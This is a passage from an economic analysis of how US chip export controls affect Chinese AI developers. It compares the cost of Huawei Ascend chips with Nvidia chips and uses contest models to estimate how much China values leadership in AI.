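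Model developers reported delays as well. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was now aiming for the end of the year. The new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to KIberblick. Moonshot warned that if it lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Moonshot has also given up a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026).

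The rule is probably not the only cause of Z.AI's delay. It took effect in the second half of November, and existing data centres had another 90 days to obtain licences. KIberblick also mentions new protections against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Moonshot's warning is closer to a direct estimate of what foreign chips are worth to a Chinese developer, although a company that wants sympathy or subsidies has reason to overstate the harm.

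### Escalation, discouragement or a shortage

The budget changes appear to support two opposite theories. Companies are giving domestic chips a larger share of their money, as expected if a country responds to a setback by trying harder. They are also planning to invest less than they otherwise would, which is the discouragement effect. In the lottery contest, if losing rented chips raised the laggard's unit cost from three times the leader's to four times, its spending would fall by 15% and its effective effort by 36%.

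But a higher domestic share is weak evidence of escalation, because the share rises whenever foreign chips become unavailable. The example below uses invented figures for a company that had planned to spend 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and 30 billion on domestic ones. The rule then halved the amount it could spend on Nvidia chips.

| Billion yuan | Nvidia | Domestic | Total spent | Domestic share | Ordered but not delivered |
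|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| Escalation | 15 | 55 | 70 | 79% | 0 |
| Discouragement | 15 | 35 | 50 | 70% | 0 |
| Shortage | 15 | 35 | 50 | 70% | 10 |

The domestic share rises in all three cases. A discouraged company and one that cannot get enough chips both spend 50 billion yuan, and differ only in what they tried to buy. The company facing a shortage wants to spend 60 billion, but its suppliers can deliver only 35 billion yuan's worth of chips. A company that wanted to escalate during the same shortage would also spend 50 billion, with 20 billion in unfilled orders.

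A shortage is the best-supported explanation so far. Reuters's sources said domestic production could not keep up with demand, and even before the rule Huawei was selling every chip it could make. At the price reported for DeepSeek's order, about $16,000 per chip, half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy roughly 140,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is 44% of the number Epoch AI thought Huawei could make in 2026, and Tencent is only one customer. Across the industry, rented capacity was due to grow by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, and Huawei would have to triple its 2026 output to supply that much by itself.

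Tencent has also been in this position before, when a GPU shortage kept its 2025 spending below plan.

Alibaba's possible change of target is harder to explain this way, because a company that expected the shortage to end soon could delay its purchases and keep its long-term target. The explanation may be discouragement, if Wu concluded that computing on domestic chips would cost too much to justify 20 gigawatts. Or he may expect the shortage to last for years, as Huawei's Eric Xu does.

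Companies could also be holding back because they don't know what Washington will do. A buyer that might get permission in February to rent Blackwell chips has good reason not to commit the money to Ascends in December. Low spending in early 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that companies are discouraged. Spending after the licensing decisions would be better evidence either way.

### Figures to look for in 2027

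In September 2026, before the rule, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecast that Chinese capital spending on AI would double to 932 billion yuan in 2026 and exceed 1.2 trillion in 2027. This already implied that growth would slow from 100% to about 29%, so the rule could be only part of the reason for the slower growth that Reuters's sources expect. A 2027 total well below 1.2 trillion yuan would suggest that the rule had reduced spending, and a total below 932 billion would be an actual fall. Only a total clearly above 1.2 trillion would count as escalation.

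However, a rise in capital spending does not necessarily mean that a company is spending more on chips. Companies usually record chip rental as an operating cost spread over several years, but record a purchase as capital spending all at once. If Tencent stopped renting Nvidia chips abroad and spent the same money on Ascends, its capital spending would rise but its total spending would not. A fair comparison has to add rental payments to capital spending in both years.

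Orders and prices would show whether companies are discouraged or chips are scarce. Huawei's order backlog, waiting times and prices should all increase if chips are scarce, but if companies are discouraged, the backlog and waiting times should shrink and prices should not rise. Higher prices could raise total spending without adding computing, which might look like escalation. The number of chips delivered, converted to H100-equivalents, would show whether computing had also increased.

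If a shortage alone is holding companies back, their spending should rise with production until it reaches what they had planned before the rule. There would be escalation only if spending and unfilled orders together exceeded those plans by more than higher prices can explain. Large prepayments to chipmakers, or investment in new factories by companies that normally only buy chips, would be further evidence of escalation.

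### The companies' choices and Beijing's

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had budgeted for Nvidia chips, but they are moving that money to replacements because a US rule threatens their supply. The extra cost of switching is part of the imposed premium. Like DeepSeek's order, it is weak evidence of how much the companies value beating American rivals.

The Chinese state might fund more chip factories or build more of its national computing network while private investment slows, so a fall in these companies' spending would not mean that Beijing was discouraged. A rise in state-led investment also should not count as evidence of what private companies want.

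Beijing's policy on the H200 is likely to be more revealing than the companies' budgets. Its limits on imports did relatively little harm to Chinese AI while developers could also train abroad. If the new rule closes most overseas data centres to those developers, keeping out H200s will hurt them more.

If Beijing cared most about catching up quickly, it would now let in many more H200 chips, provided that Washington's earlier approvals still stand. Continued refusal would suggest that Beijing cares more about protecting the market for domestic chipmakers, or about independence from American supply, than about computing power in the next few years.

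## What the extra cost amounts to, and who pays it

Chinese companies that buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia usually pay more for each unit of computing. The difference depends on the price of the Ascend, what the buyer measures, and which Nvidia chip was the alternative. Under reasonable assumptions, Huawei's computing ranges from a fifth cheaper to more than six times as expensive.

### What an Ascend 950DT costs

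Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000. AsiaAI.FYI's estimate for DeepSeek's order works out to $16,000 per chip.

Better evidence came from Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (10 September 2026). Two people told Reuters that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,300) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on contract terms. That puts the July price between about 167,000 and 208,000 yuan ($24,800 to $31,000), so both of the lower estimates were probably too low even before the rise.

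Bloomberg separately reported that Huawei had raised the price of its most powerful accelerator by about 60% over the summer, according to *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*. If that rise brought the price to 250,000 yuan, the earlier price was about 156,000 yuan ($23,300). The two reports could both be right, because they may start from different dates or contracts.

Customers may not pay the quoted price. Huawei had not begun to ship the 950DT in volume, and a large customer may have negotiated a discount or signed earlier. At the full 250,000 yuan, DeepSeek's order would cost 40 billion yuan ($6 billion), more than twice the published estimate. The 15 billion yuan that Tencent may move to domestic suppliers would buy 60,000 chips at that price, but roughly 140,000 at $16,000 each.

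### The premium over a B300

The cost premium compares what two chips charge for the same amount of performance:

premium = (Ascend price ÷ Ascend performance) ÷ (Nvidia price ÷ Nvidia performance)

A premium of 1 means equal cost. Epoch AI puts the B300 at roughly $40,000, with 13.5 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The 950DT has 2 PFLOPS at 4 bits and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. At 8 bits, the B300 has about 4.5 PFLOPS, according to Nvidia's specifications, and the 950DT has 1 PFLOPS.

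| Price of a 950DT | Basis | 4-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | Estimate for DeepSeek's order | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| $20,000 | Epoch AI's assumption | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| $37,300 | Huawei's reported quote, September 2026 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The 4-bit column is the worst for Huawei because the B300 triples its speed when it moves from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, while the 950DT only doubles its speed. A developer that trains in 8-bit numbers doesn't benefit from the B300's extra 4-bit speed. Bandwidth is the better measure for decode, and the Ascend costs less than twice as much per unit of bandwidth, even at the highest price.

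As a rough check, DeepSeek's own figures show that an Ascend card earned 46% as much per hour as a GPU. If the GPU was a B300 at $40,000 and the Ascend cost $37,300, each dollar spent on Ascends earned about half as much as a dollar spent on GPUs, which implies a premium of 2.0. That is close to the 1.9 for bandwidth, as expected for a company that uses its Ascends to serve models. The agreement may be partly luck, since DeepSeek's two figures are not strictly comparable.

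Nvidia's prices are also rising. Ford and King (2026) reported increases of about 15% for its Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. If the B300's price rose by the same percentage from $40,000, the premiums in the bottom row would fall to 5.5, 3.6 and 1.6.

The 950DT is also by far the most expensive Huawei chip per unit of computing power. The next table uses Reuters' prices for all three chips and measures arithmetic performance in H100-equivalents.

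| Chip | Price at the start of 2026 | Price in September 2026 | Arithmetic premium over a B300 | Bandwidth premium over a B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | About 90,000 yuan | More than 110,000 yuan | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 950PR | About 60,000 yuan | More than 80,000 yuan | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 950DT | Not yet on sale | More than 250,000 yuan | 4.2 | 1.9 |

On paper, a 910C or a 950PR was only moderately worse value than Nvidia's current chip, but buyers could hardly get either Huawei chip.

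At September prices, the 430,000 910Cs and 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026 would sell for about 107 billion yuan ($16 billion). B300s with the same total rated performance would cost about $12.6 billion, so Chinese buyers would together pay roughly $3.3 billion, or about a quarter, more. Including the estimate's 320,000 950DTs would raise the total price to $28 billion and the extra cost to about $12 billion.

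The smaller figure is probably closer to what buyers paid in 2026, because Huawei expected to ship the 950DT in volume only around the end of the year. It may still be too high, since many customers bought before prices rose. Even $12 billion would be about 9% of the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium Group forecast for Chinese capital spending on AI in 2026.

### Other chips a Chinese buyer might have had

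No Chinese company can legally buy a B300, so the comparison above measures a Chinese company's disadvantage against an American one. Measuring what a refusal by Beijing costs requires a comparison with a chip that Washington would let the Chinese company buy.

In the autumn of 2025 that chip was the H20, which AsiaAI.FYI prices at $15,000 to $25,000. A 910C cost about $13,400 at the start of 2026 and did five times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so the H20 cost six to ten times as much per unit of arithmetic. Their costs per TB/s of bandwidth were about the same, at $4,200 for the 910C and $3,750 to $6,250 for the H20. Beijing's campaign against the H20 therefore added almost nothing to the hardware costs of a company that could get a 910C instead. Such a company still had to rewrite its software, and many companies could not get a 910C.

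The H200 is a much better chip than the 950DT, with about 2 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic and, by Nvidia's specifications, 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. At Huawei's September quote, the 950DT would provide cheaper arithmetic only if an H200 cost more than about $74,000, and cheaper bandwidth only if it cost more than about $45,000. Epoch AI puts the newer and faster B300 at $40,000, below both prices, so the H200 was very probably better value.

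Buyers can also turn to smugglers, at a higher price. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to a chip markup of $2.8 million. If that is the extra cost of a 72-chip rack, it adds about $39,000 per chip, roughly doubling the price of a B300.

| Chip | Assumed price | Cost per 8-bit PFLOPS | Cost per TB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | $37,300 | $9,300 |
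| H20 | $15,000 to $25,000 | $51,000 to $84,000 | $3,750 to $6,250 |
| H200 | $30,000 (illustrative) | $15,200 | $6,250 |
| B300, legal purchase outside China | $40,000 | $8,900 | $5,000 |
| B300, smuggled into China | $79,000 (if the markup is for a rack) | $17,600 | $9,900 |

At double the normal price, a smuggled B300 would cost less than half as much as a 950DT per unit of arithmetic, but slightly more per unit of bandwidth. On these figures, a company has a strong financial reason to smuggle chips for training and very little reason to do so for decode, especially as smuggled hardware may come without a warranty or support.

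### The imposed and the chosen premium

The imposed premium is the part of the extra cost that US controls cause, and the chosen premium is the part that Beijing adds by refusing chips its companies could legally buy. For a company with an American licence for H200s but no permission from Beijing to import them, the imposed premium is the extra cost of using H200s instead of the B300s it would prefer, and the chosen premium is the further cost of using 950DTs instead of H200s.

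With the illustrative H200 price of $30,000, the two steps look like this:

| | Imposed: H200 over B300 | Chosen: 950DT over H200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Measured in money, Beijing's decision accounts for 78% of the extra cost of arithmetic. If the H200 cost $40,000, the chosen premium would fall to 1.8 for arithmetic and 1.1 for bandwidth.

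The split is less clear than the table suggests, because American policy also affects the price of the 950DT. The memory controls of December 2024 made HBM scarce in China, and Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* also attributes the shortage of 950s to US restrictions on chipmaking tools. If HBM were plentiful and a 950DT cost $20,000, refusing an H200 would raise the cost of arithmetic by only about a third and would reduce the cost of bandwidth by a fifth. Beijing's refusal is expensive largely because Washington's controls have made the substitute expensive. The refusal also raises the price of Ascends, since letting in more H200s would reduce demand for them.

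The split between imposed and chosen premiums also varies by buyer. A company without an American licence pays only an imposed premium. Both governments bar state-funded data centres from buying B200s, and lifting only one ban would still leave the data centres unable to buy them, so any division of the blame is arbitrary. ByteDance and Tencent are the clearest cases of a chosen premium, because Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had cleared them to buy.

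Replacing the 180,000 excluded H200s would take about 356,000 950DTs to match their arithmetic or 216,000 to match their bandwidth. At the September quote, matching the arithmetic would cost $7.9 billion more than buying the H200s at $30,000 each, and matching the bandwidth would cost $2.6 billion more.

The companies could not have spent that money on 950DTs in 2026, because Huawei could not make enough of them. Beijing also let companies install H200s outside the mainland. Refusing H200s therefore mainly caused companies inconvenience and delay, and left them with less computing power.

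With the imposed premium, too, a price comparison understates the harm from US controls, because it covers only the chips that China can get. Renting Nvidia chips abroad spared Chinese developers the cost of switching to Ascend, and Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the computing that the November rule threatens.

### What makes an Ascend expensive

The 950PR and the 950DT contain the same pair of dies, but the 950DT costs at least three times as much. The difference of about 170,000 yuan ($25,300) must cover its better memory, any extra packaging cost and a larger profit. Poor yields at SMIC affect both versions, so they cannot explain most of the 950DT's price.

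The dies are cheap. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. That is about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies, or $345 for the two in a 910C. If SMIC's dies cost five times as much, a pair would cost about $1,700, or 5% of the price of a 950DT. Low yields do more harm by limiting how many chips Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues calculated that small improvements beyond their forecast would let SMIC produce several million Ascend dies while using less of its capacity.

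Chinese chipmakers have increasingly turned to the grey market for HBM, where it typically costs several times what foreign buyers pay, according to Reuters' sources. Epoch AI uses a price of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, which it calls very conservative. The 144 GB in a 950DT would cost about $2,200 at that price and $10,800 at five times that price. Packaging failures raise the cost further. If one chip in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, Huawei has to buy 25% more memory than goes into the chips it sells. Chinese HBM avoids the smugglers' markup, but CXMT's low yields make it expensive too.

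The extra electricity is a much smaller cost. CloudMatrix 384 draws about 317 kilowatts more than Nvidia racks with the same 16-bit performance, or 2.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. That would cost about 970,000 yuan ($145,000) at Inner Mongolia's price for renewable power. The system's 384 chips would cost 42 million yuan at the September price, so the extra power adds 2.3% of their price each year, or about 12% over five years. These percentages would double in a region where electricity is twice as expensive. The estimate leaves out the larger power supply and additional cooling that the buyer also needs.

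The cost of engineers' time per chip depends on how many chips the customer has. Suppose that moving a developer's software to Ascend takes 200 engineers a year, at a million yuan each. For DeepSeek, with 160,000 chips, that would be 1,250 yuan per chip, or half a percent of the price of a 950DT. For a company with 1,000 chips, it would be 200,000 yuan per chip, almost as much as the hardware. DeepSeek's published code should spare smaller companies much of this work.

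Lower utilisation affects every chip, however many a company buys. If Ascend's software gets a quarter less of the rated performance out of its hardware than Nvidia's does, a buyer needs a third more chips to do the same work. At 250,000 yuan each, that adds about 83,000 yuan ($12,400) for every chip in the original plan. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's customers to achieve higher utilisation but gives no figure for the difference, which varies with the task. Huawei found no such penalty in serving when it tested R1. DeepSeek's R2 run failed and produced no finished model.

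| Extra cost | Assumption | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC's cost five times TSMC's | 5% of a 950DT's price |
| Grey-market HBM | $15 to $75 per GB | 6% to 29% of a 950DT's price |
| Electricity | Five years in Inner Mongolia | 12% of a 910C's price |
| Engineers' time | 200 engineers for a year | 0.5% of a 950DT's price for DeepSeek, 80% for a buyer of 1,000 chips |
| Lower utilisation | A quarter less than on Nvidia's chips | 33% more chips |

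The first two rows show the full cost of the dies and memory, so the excess over Nvidia's costs is smaller than those figures. For a large buyer, only memory and utilisation come near a third of the chip's price.

### How much of the price is scarcity

Even on the higher assumptions, the dies and memory together cost about $12,500. The remaining $24,800 of the 950DT's price has to cover packaging, circuit boards, testing, research and Huawei's profit. Memory could explain the whole price gap between the 950DT and the 950PR only if it cost about $176 more per gigabyte, almost 12 times Epoch AI's conservative price.

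Reuters' sources attributed the price rises to the cost of HBM. Bloomberg, as relayed in AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer*, attributed them to demand rapidly outstripping supply. Both probably contributed, but rising prices for Huawei's other chips favour Bloomberg's explanation.

The 950PR's price rose by about a third, although the chip probably contains no HBM. *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* describes its memory as traditional DDR and gives a planned launch price of only 50,000 yuan. Ordinary memory was also getting more expensive, which could explain part of the rise. The 910C's price rose by more than a fifth, although Huawei had bought most of its memory in 2024. Even of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's model for 2026, only a quarter contain smuggled HBM.

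When a chipmaker sells everything it can make, its price depends on what the last buyer will pay, which can be far above the cost of production. At DeepSeek's reported rate of 118 yuan an hour, a 950DT in constant use would bring in its full price of 250,000 yuan in 88 days, before the cost of servers, power and staff. A buyer with paying customers and no better chip can therefore accept a high premium.

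Other Chinese chipmakers benefited from the same shortage. According to Reuters, Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. 华尔街见闻 reported Cambricon's response that it had announced no price rise. Cambricon was already very profitable, earning 1.03 billion yuan on revenue of 2.9 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Huawei's margin on Ascend is not public, but it could plausibly be as high, since Huawei has a similar shortage and a larger share of the market.

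Prices driven up by scarcity should fall as supply grows. CXMT plans to expand its HBM3E output significantly in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). But Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are also testing that memory for their own processors, so Huawei will have to compete for it.

### Who bears the cost

The cloud companies and AI developers that buy Ascends pay most of the premium at first. They also bear the cost of rewriting software and of any chips that sit idle. Some also have to wait for their chips. DeepSeek asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to deliver its order faster, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), so even a customer with plenty of money may need political help to get chips. ByteDance turned to a smaller supplier, Iluvatar. One of Reuters'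 sources said Iluvatar doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026, partly by diverting chips it had meant to use itself.

Developers can pass some of the extra cost on to their users, who then either pay more or give up the service. Rai (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised the prices of its AI services several-fold in August 2026. The company faced heavy spending on computing at the time, but strong demand or pressure from investors could also explain the increase.

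The state pays the premium in full when it buys the chips itself, for example through a publicly funded computing centre. When state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom buy Ascends, the cost reduces their profits and so the returns to their shareholders, including the state. The state's direct help to private buyers is small by comparison. The provincial electricity discount saves about 2,200 yuan per chip per year, less than 1% of the price of a 950DT. While supply is fixed, larger subsidies for buyers would not necessarily make chips more affordable, because Huawei could raise its prices.

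Huawei bears the cost of failed dies and packages, development work, and the engineers it sends to customers. It has also committed tens of thousands of its chips to outside developers, according to Epoch AI. Every 10,000 910Cs it sets aside would otherwise sell for about 1.1 billion yuan. But the shortage lets Huawei recover much of this through higher prices, so at the moment it probably gains more than it loses from the restrictions on Nvidia's sales in China.

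This matters for the cost to China as a whole. When Tencent pays Huawei a scarcity margin, Tencent is worse off, but the money stays in the country and can pay for research or new production. If half of the 950DT's price were margin, the resources China used to make one would be worth about $18,600. The premium over a B300 would then be 2.1 for 8-bit arithmetic, and bandwidth would cost slightly less. (The B300's price includes Nvidia's margin too, but that money would leave China.)

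Some of the premium leaves China, since smugglers and foreign distributors profit from the grey-market memory. Epoch AI estimates that 80,000 950DTs will use smuggled HBM in 2026, with 96 GB in each chip. At $15 to $75 per gigabyte, that memory would cost between $115 million and $576 million. This is at most about 5% of the $12 billion premium that all of Huawei's 2026 chips would carry over equivalent B300s.

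## What the spending shows about how China values the prize

Chinese companies pay more than American ones for each unit of computing, but in the contest models this doesn't imply that China values success in AI very highly. In both the lottery and the all-pay auction, the ratio of the two sides' spending depends only on how much each side values the prize, not on the price of computing.

### Why a high unit cost is weak evidence

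Suppose the prize is worth V₁ to the leader and V₂ to the laggard. The lottery's conditions for each side's best level of effort then become:

V₁·e₂/(e₁ + e₂)² = c₁ and V₂·e₁/(e₁ + e₂)² = c₂

Multiplying the leader's equation by e₁ and the laggard's by e₂ turns the right-hand sides into outlays, c₁·e₁ and c₂·e₂. The left-hand sides become V₁ and V₂, each times the same fraction, e₁·e₂/(e₁ + e₂)². Dividing one equation by the other removes that fraction:

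laggard's outlay ÷ leader's outlay = V₂ ÷ V₁

Corchón derives the same relation for any two-sided contest in which effort has a constant unit cost and the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts.

In the all-pay auction, the result holds for average outlays. *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions* (Yoon, 2017) gives expected spending as v₂/2 for the leader and v₂²/(2v₁) for the laggard when a unit of effort costs one. With other unit costs, v is V/c, and the expected outlays are c₁·v₂/2 and c₂·v₂²/(2v₁). The ratio of the laggard's outlay to the leader's is c₂·v₂/(c₁·v₁), which again equals V₂/V₁.

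A laggard that spends as much in total as the leader values the prize equally, even if it pays four times as much per unit. If it spends a third as much, it values the prize a third as highly, whatever its chips cost. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) calls a contestant's valuation its "motivation" and the effectiveness of its effort its "strength". In these terms, the high price of an Ascend is evidence of China's weakness, and only its total spending is evidence of its motivation.

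The result depends on how the model represents strength. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues give each side's spending its own exponent, which is higher for the stronger side, so each extra 1% of spending brings that side a bigger percentage gain. The ratio of the two sides' spending then equals the ratio of their valuations multiplied by the ratio of their exponents. If the leader's exponent were twice the laggard's, a laggard that spent 15% as much as the leader would value the prize 30% as highly.

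Unit costs do affect how large a prize the spending implies. In the lottery, each side's outlay equals its valuation times its own chance of winning times its rival's chance. For given outlays, a higher Chinese unit cost means China gets less computing and is less likely to win, so the prize must be worth more to explain the spending. But the implied American valuation rises by the same proportion. A large cost premium combined with heavy spending therefore suggests that the prize is valuable to both sides rather than that China is unusually eager to win it.

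### What a single purchase shows

A buyer who cares only about the contest pays c for another unit of effort only if

V × (added chance of winning) ≥ c

This condition would give a minimum value for the prize, but nobody knows how much one more chip improves China's chances. At Huawei's September quote, an Ascend 950DT costs about $37,300. If one chip raised China's chance of winning by one in a million, the prize would have to be worth at least $37 billion. If it raised the chance by only one in a hundred million, the minimum would be $3.7 trillion.

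Chips also earn money. At DeepSeek's reported rates, a busy 950DT could earn back its price in about three months, before other costs. The c in the condition should be the cost after subtracting this income. For a company with enough paying customers, c may be zero or negative, in which case buying the chip makes sense even if the company places no value on beating anyone.

### A low and a high estimate

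Spending totals allow a rough estimate of how much China values the prize relative to the United States. For the low case, the investment firm Capital Group expects major Chinese technology companies to make $118 billion in capital expenditures in 2026 and American ones to make $791 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

The high case uses forecasts by the credit-rating agency Moody's, reported in Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026). Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion in 2026 and the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion. The high case adds a year's share of the reported state plan, about $59 billion, to the top of the Chinese range, for a Chinese total of $224 billion.

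Moody's range seems to include ByteDance. At their June-quarter pace, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would together spend almost $80 billion a year. ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). That would bring the four companies' total to almost $150 billion.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
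| Chinese outlay, 2026 | $118 billion | $224 billion |
| American outlay, 2026 | $791 billion | $785 billion |
| Chinese valuation relative to American | 15% | 29% |
| Value of the prize to China in the lottery, if unit costs are equal | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| The same, if China's unit cost is four times as high | $3.4 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

If the models fit, China values the prize between a seventh and a third as much as the United States does. The dollar values in the last two rows are much less reliable, because they are calculated as if one year's spending were the whole contest.

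Chinese data centres are cheaper to build, so Moody's and others caution against taking the spending gap at face value. That is reasonable when comparing how much capacity each country will have. The lower building costs do not affect the estimate of relative valuations, because China's unit cost already includes cheap land and construction, along with expensive chips.

The ratio of Chinese to American spending has changed little. In Capital Group's figures, Chinese companies spent 13% as much as American ones in 2025 ($57 billion against $425 billion) and 15% as much in 2026. Chinese spending doubled, but most of that growth was matched by growth in America. Both totals would grow like this if AI came to look more valuable to everyone.

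### Where the estimate goes wrong

Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want, so their spending understates how much they value the prize. They had ordered about 2 million of Nvidia's H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)*. Beijing let in very few of them, and Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. If companies had spent the full $54 billion in addition to their other spending, the low estimate would rise from 15% to 22%. Including unfilled orders for Ascends would raise it further.

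Tight budgets have a similar effect. Moody's notes that Chinese cloud companies have smaller revenues than their American rivals, a higher cost of equity and less access to cheap debt. It expects their free cash flow to fall sharply and says it could turn negative at several. In August Alibaba planned to sell $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for its AI strategy. A company short of money may stop buying chips even when another would be worth more to it than the price. American companies are also under strain (Meta's free cash flow fell by 91% in the second quarter), but they can borrow far more before they have to stop.

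The American total may also be too high for this purpose, because American companies compete mainly with one another. Corchón shows that when n equal rivals play the lottery, they together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value. Six companies would therefore spend five-sixths of it, 67% more than the half that two would spend. Dividing the American total by 1.67 would raise the estimates to 25% and 48%. A full correction would raise them less, because Chinese companies also compete with one another.

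Most American companies are spending because they expect to sell computing and AI services at a profit, not to win a national contest, and high share prices make it easy to raise the money. A Chinese commentary, Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026), attributes much of the American spending to a stock-market bubble, and argues that the bubble is useful because private investors would otherwise put too little into AI. If the bubble explanation is right, part of the $791 billion reflects investors' optimism and is weak evidence of how much the United States values beating China.

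Finally, the people making these decisions may not bear the cost. When Beijing refuses to let Tencent import an H200, Tencent bears it, so officials can impose a large cost for a small benefit. Local officials may also have their own reasons to spend. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* describes cash-strapped local governments "jumping on the AI Plus bandwagon". AI Plus is a national programme for spreading AI through the economy.

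Company budgets can also understate what a whole country stands to gain. In Corchón's model of contests between groups, each member decides separately how much to contribute to a victory that benefits them all. If effort has a constant unit cost, the group's total effort depends on what victory is worth to a single member and does not rise as members are added, because each hopes the others will contribute. Chinese companies could therefore spend modestly on AI even if it were extremely valuable to China as a whole, and the state would have good reason to add its own money.

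Most of these problems make the estimate understate how much China values the prize relative to the United States. An estimate of 15% to 29% therefore can't show that China cares little about AI, but it also doesn't support the claim that China cares more than the United States does.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

The prize could be building the most capable AI systems first, using AI widely in the economy, or not depending on foreign technology. Chinese policy documents mention all three.

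Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the best case that China wants the most capable systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper traces China's aim to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed theories of general AI among its research targets. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". By then Beijing had a state-backed institute for general AI, and Shanghai had a programme for several branches of AGI research.

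Jamestown also argues that analysts are wrong to treat advanced research and wide adoption as alternatives. Adoption brings in revenue and political support, while research gives China control of the technology, so the government has reason to pursue both. This is a persuasive reading of the documents, but governments can easily name two goals in one document, and it is harder to tell which one they choose when chips are scarce. Many of the local programmes Jamestown cites are competitions, subsidies and research centres, which cost very little compared with a large training cluster.

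The opposing case rests on what China emphasises in practice. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not achieve it. The AI Plus directive of August 2025 focuses mainly on adoption in industry, science, consumer products and government. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing on efficiency, the spread of their open models, and the use of AI in cars, phones and robots.

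Brookings acknowledges that China's approach is partly forced on it, because its companies can't match American ones in computing power. This weakens the argument from China's practice, because a country with few chips would emphasise adoption and efficiency even if it badly wanted to be first. The advisers' doubts are stronger evidence, but they date from 2025, before another year of rapid progress in AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese interest in AI that speeds up its own development, but says China is not thought to be close to achieving this.

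Statements about independence are more consistent. In the same April 2025 speech, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China could control itself. In July 2026 he called 2026–2030 a critical phase for Chinese science and technology and urged faster progress towards "high-level self-reliance", according to Global Times' *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (2026). That month he told an AI conference in Shanghai that he opposed rule by "one country" in AI, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026). Xi repeats this theme to domestic and foreign audiences, though public speeches are partly diplomacy.

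Each of these aims calls for a different model. A contest to be first to AGI could resemble the all-pay auction if the winner gained a permanent advantage, an assumption Graylin questions in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Wide adoption is hardly a contest, because a Chinese factory that uses AI well benefits whether or not American factories do the same. China seeks independence mostly to avoid a loss, and the value of independence depends on American policy, since each new restriction makes a domestic supplier more useful. Liu (2026) argues in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy* that American containment has strengthened Xi's plans. If so, export controls raise both China's costs and the value it places on overcoming the controls, and Chinese spending could rise without any change in how much China wants to be first.

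### Testing the explanations against the H200

The H200 is the best test of these motives because Beijing had to choose between computing power and independence. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes how Chinese commentators debated this choice after the United States approved H200 sales in December 2025.

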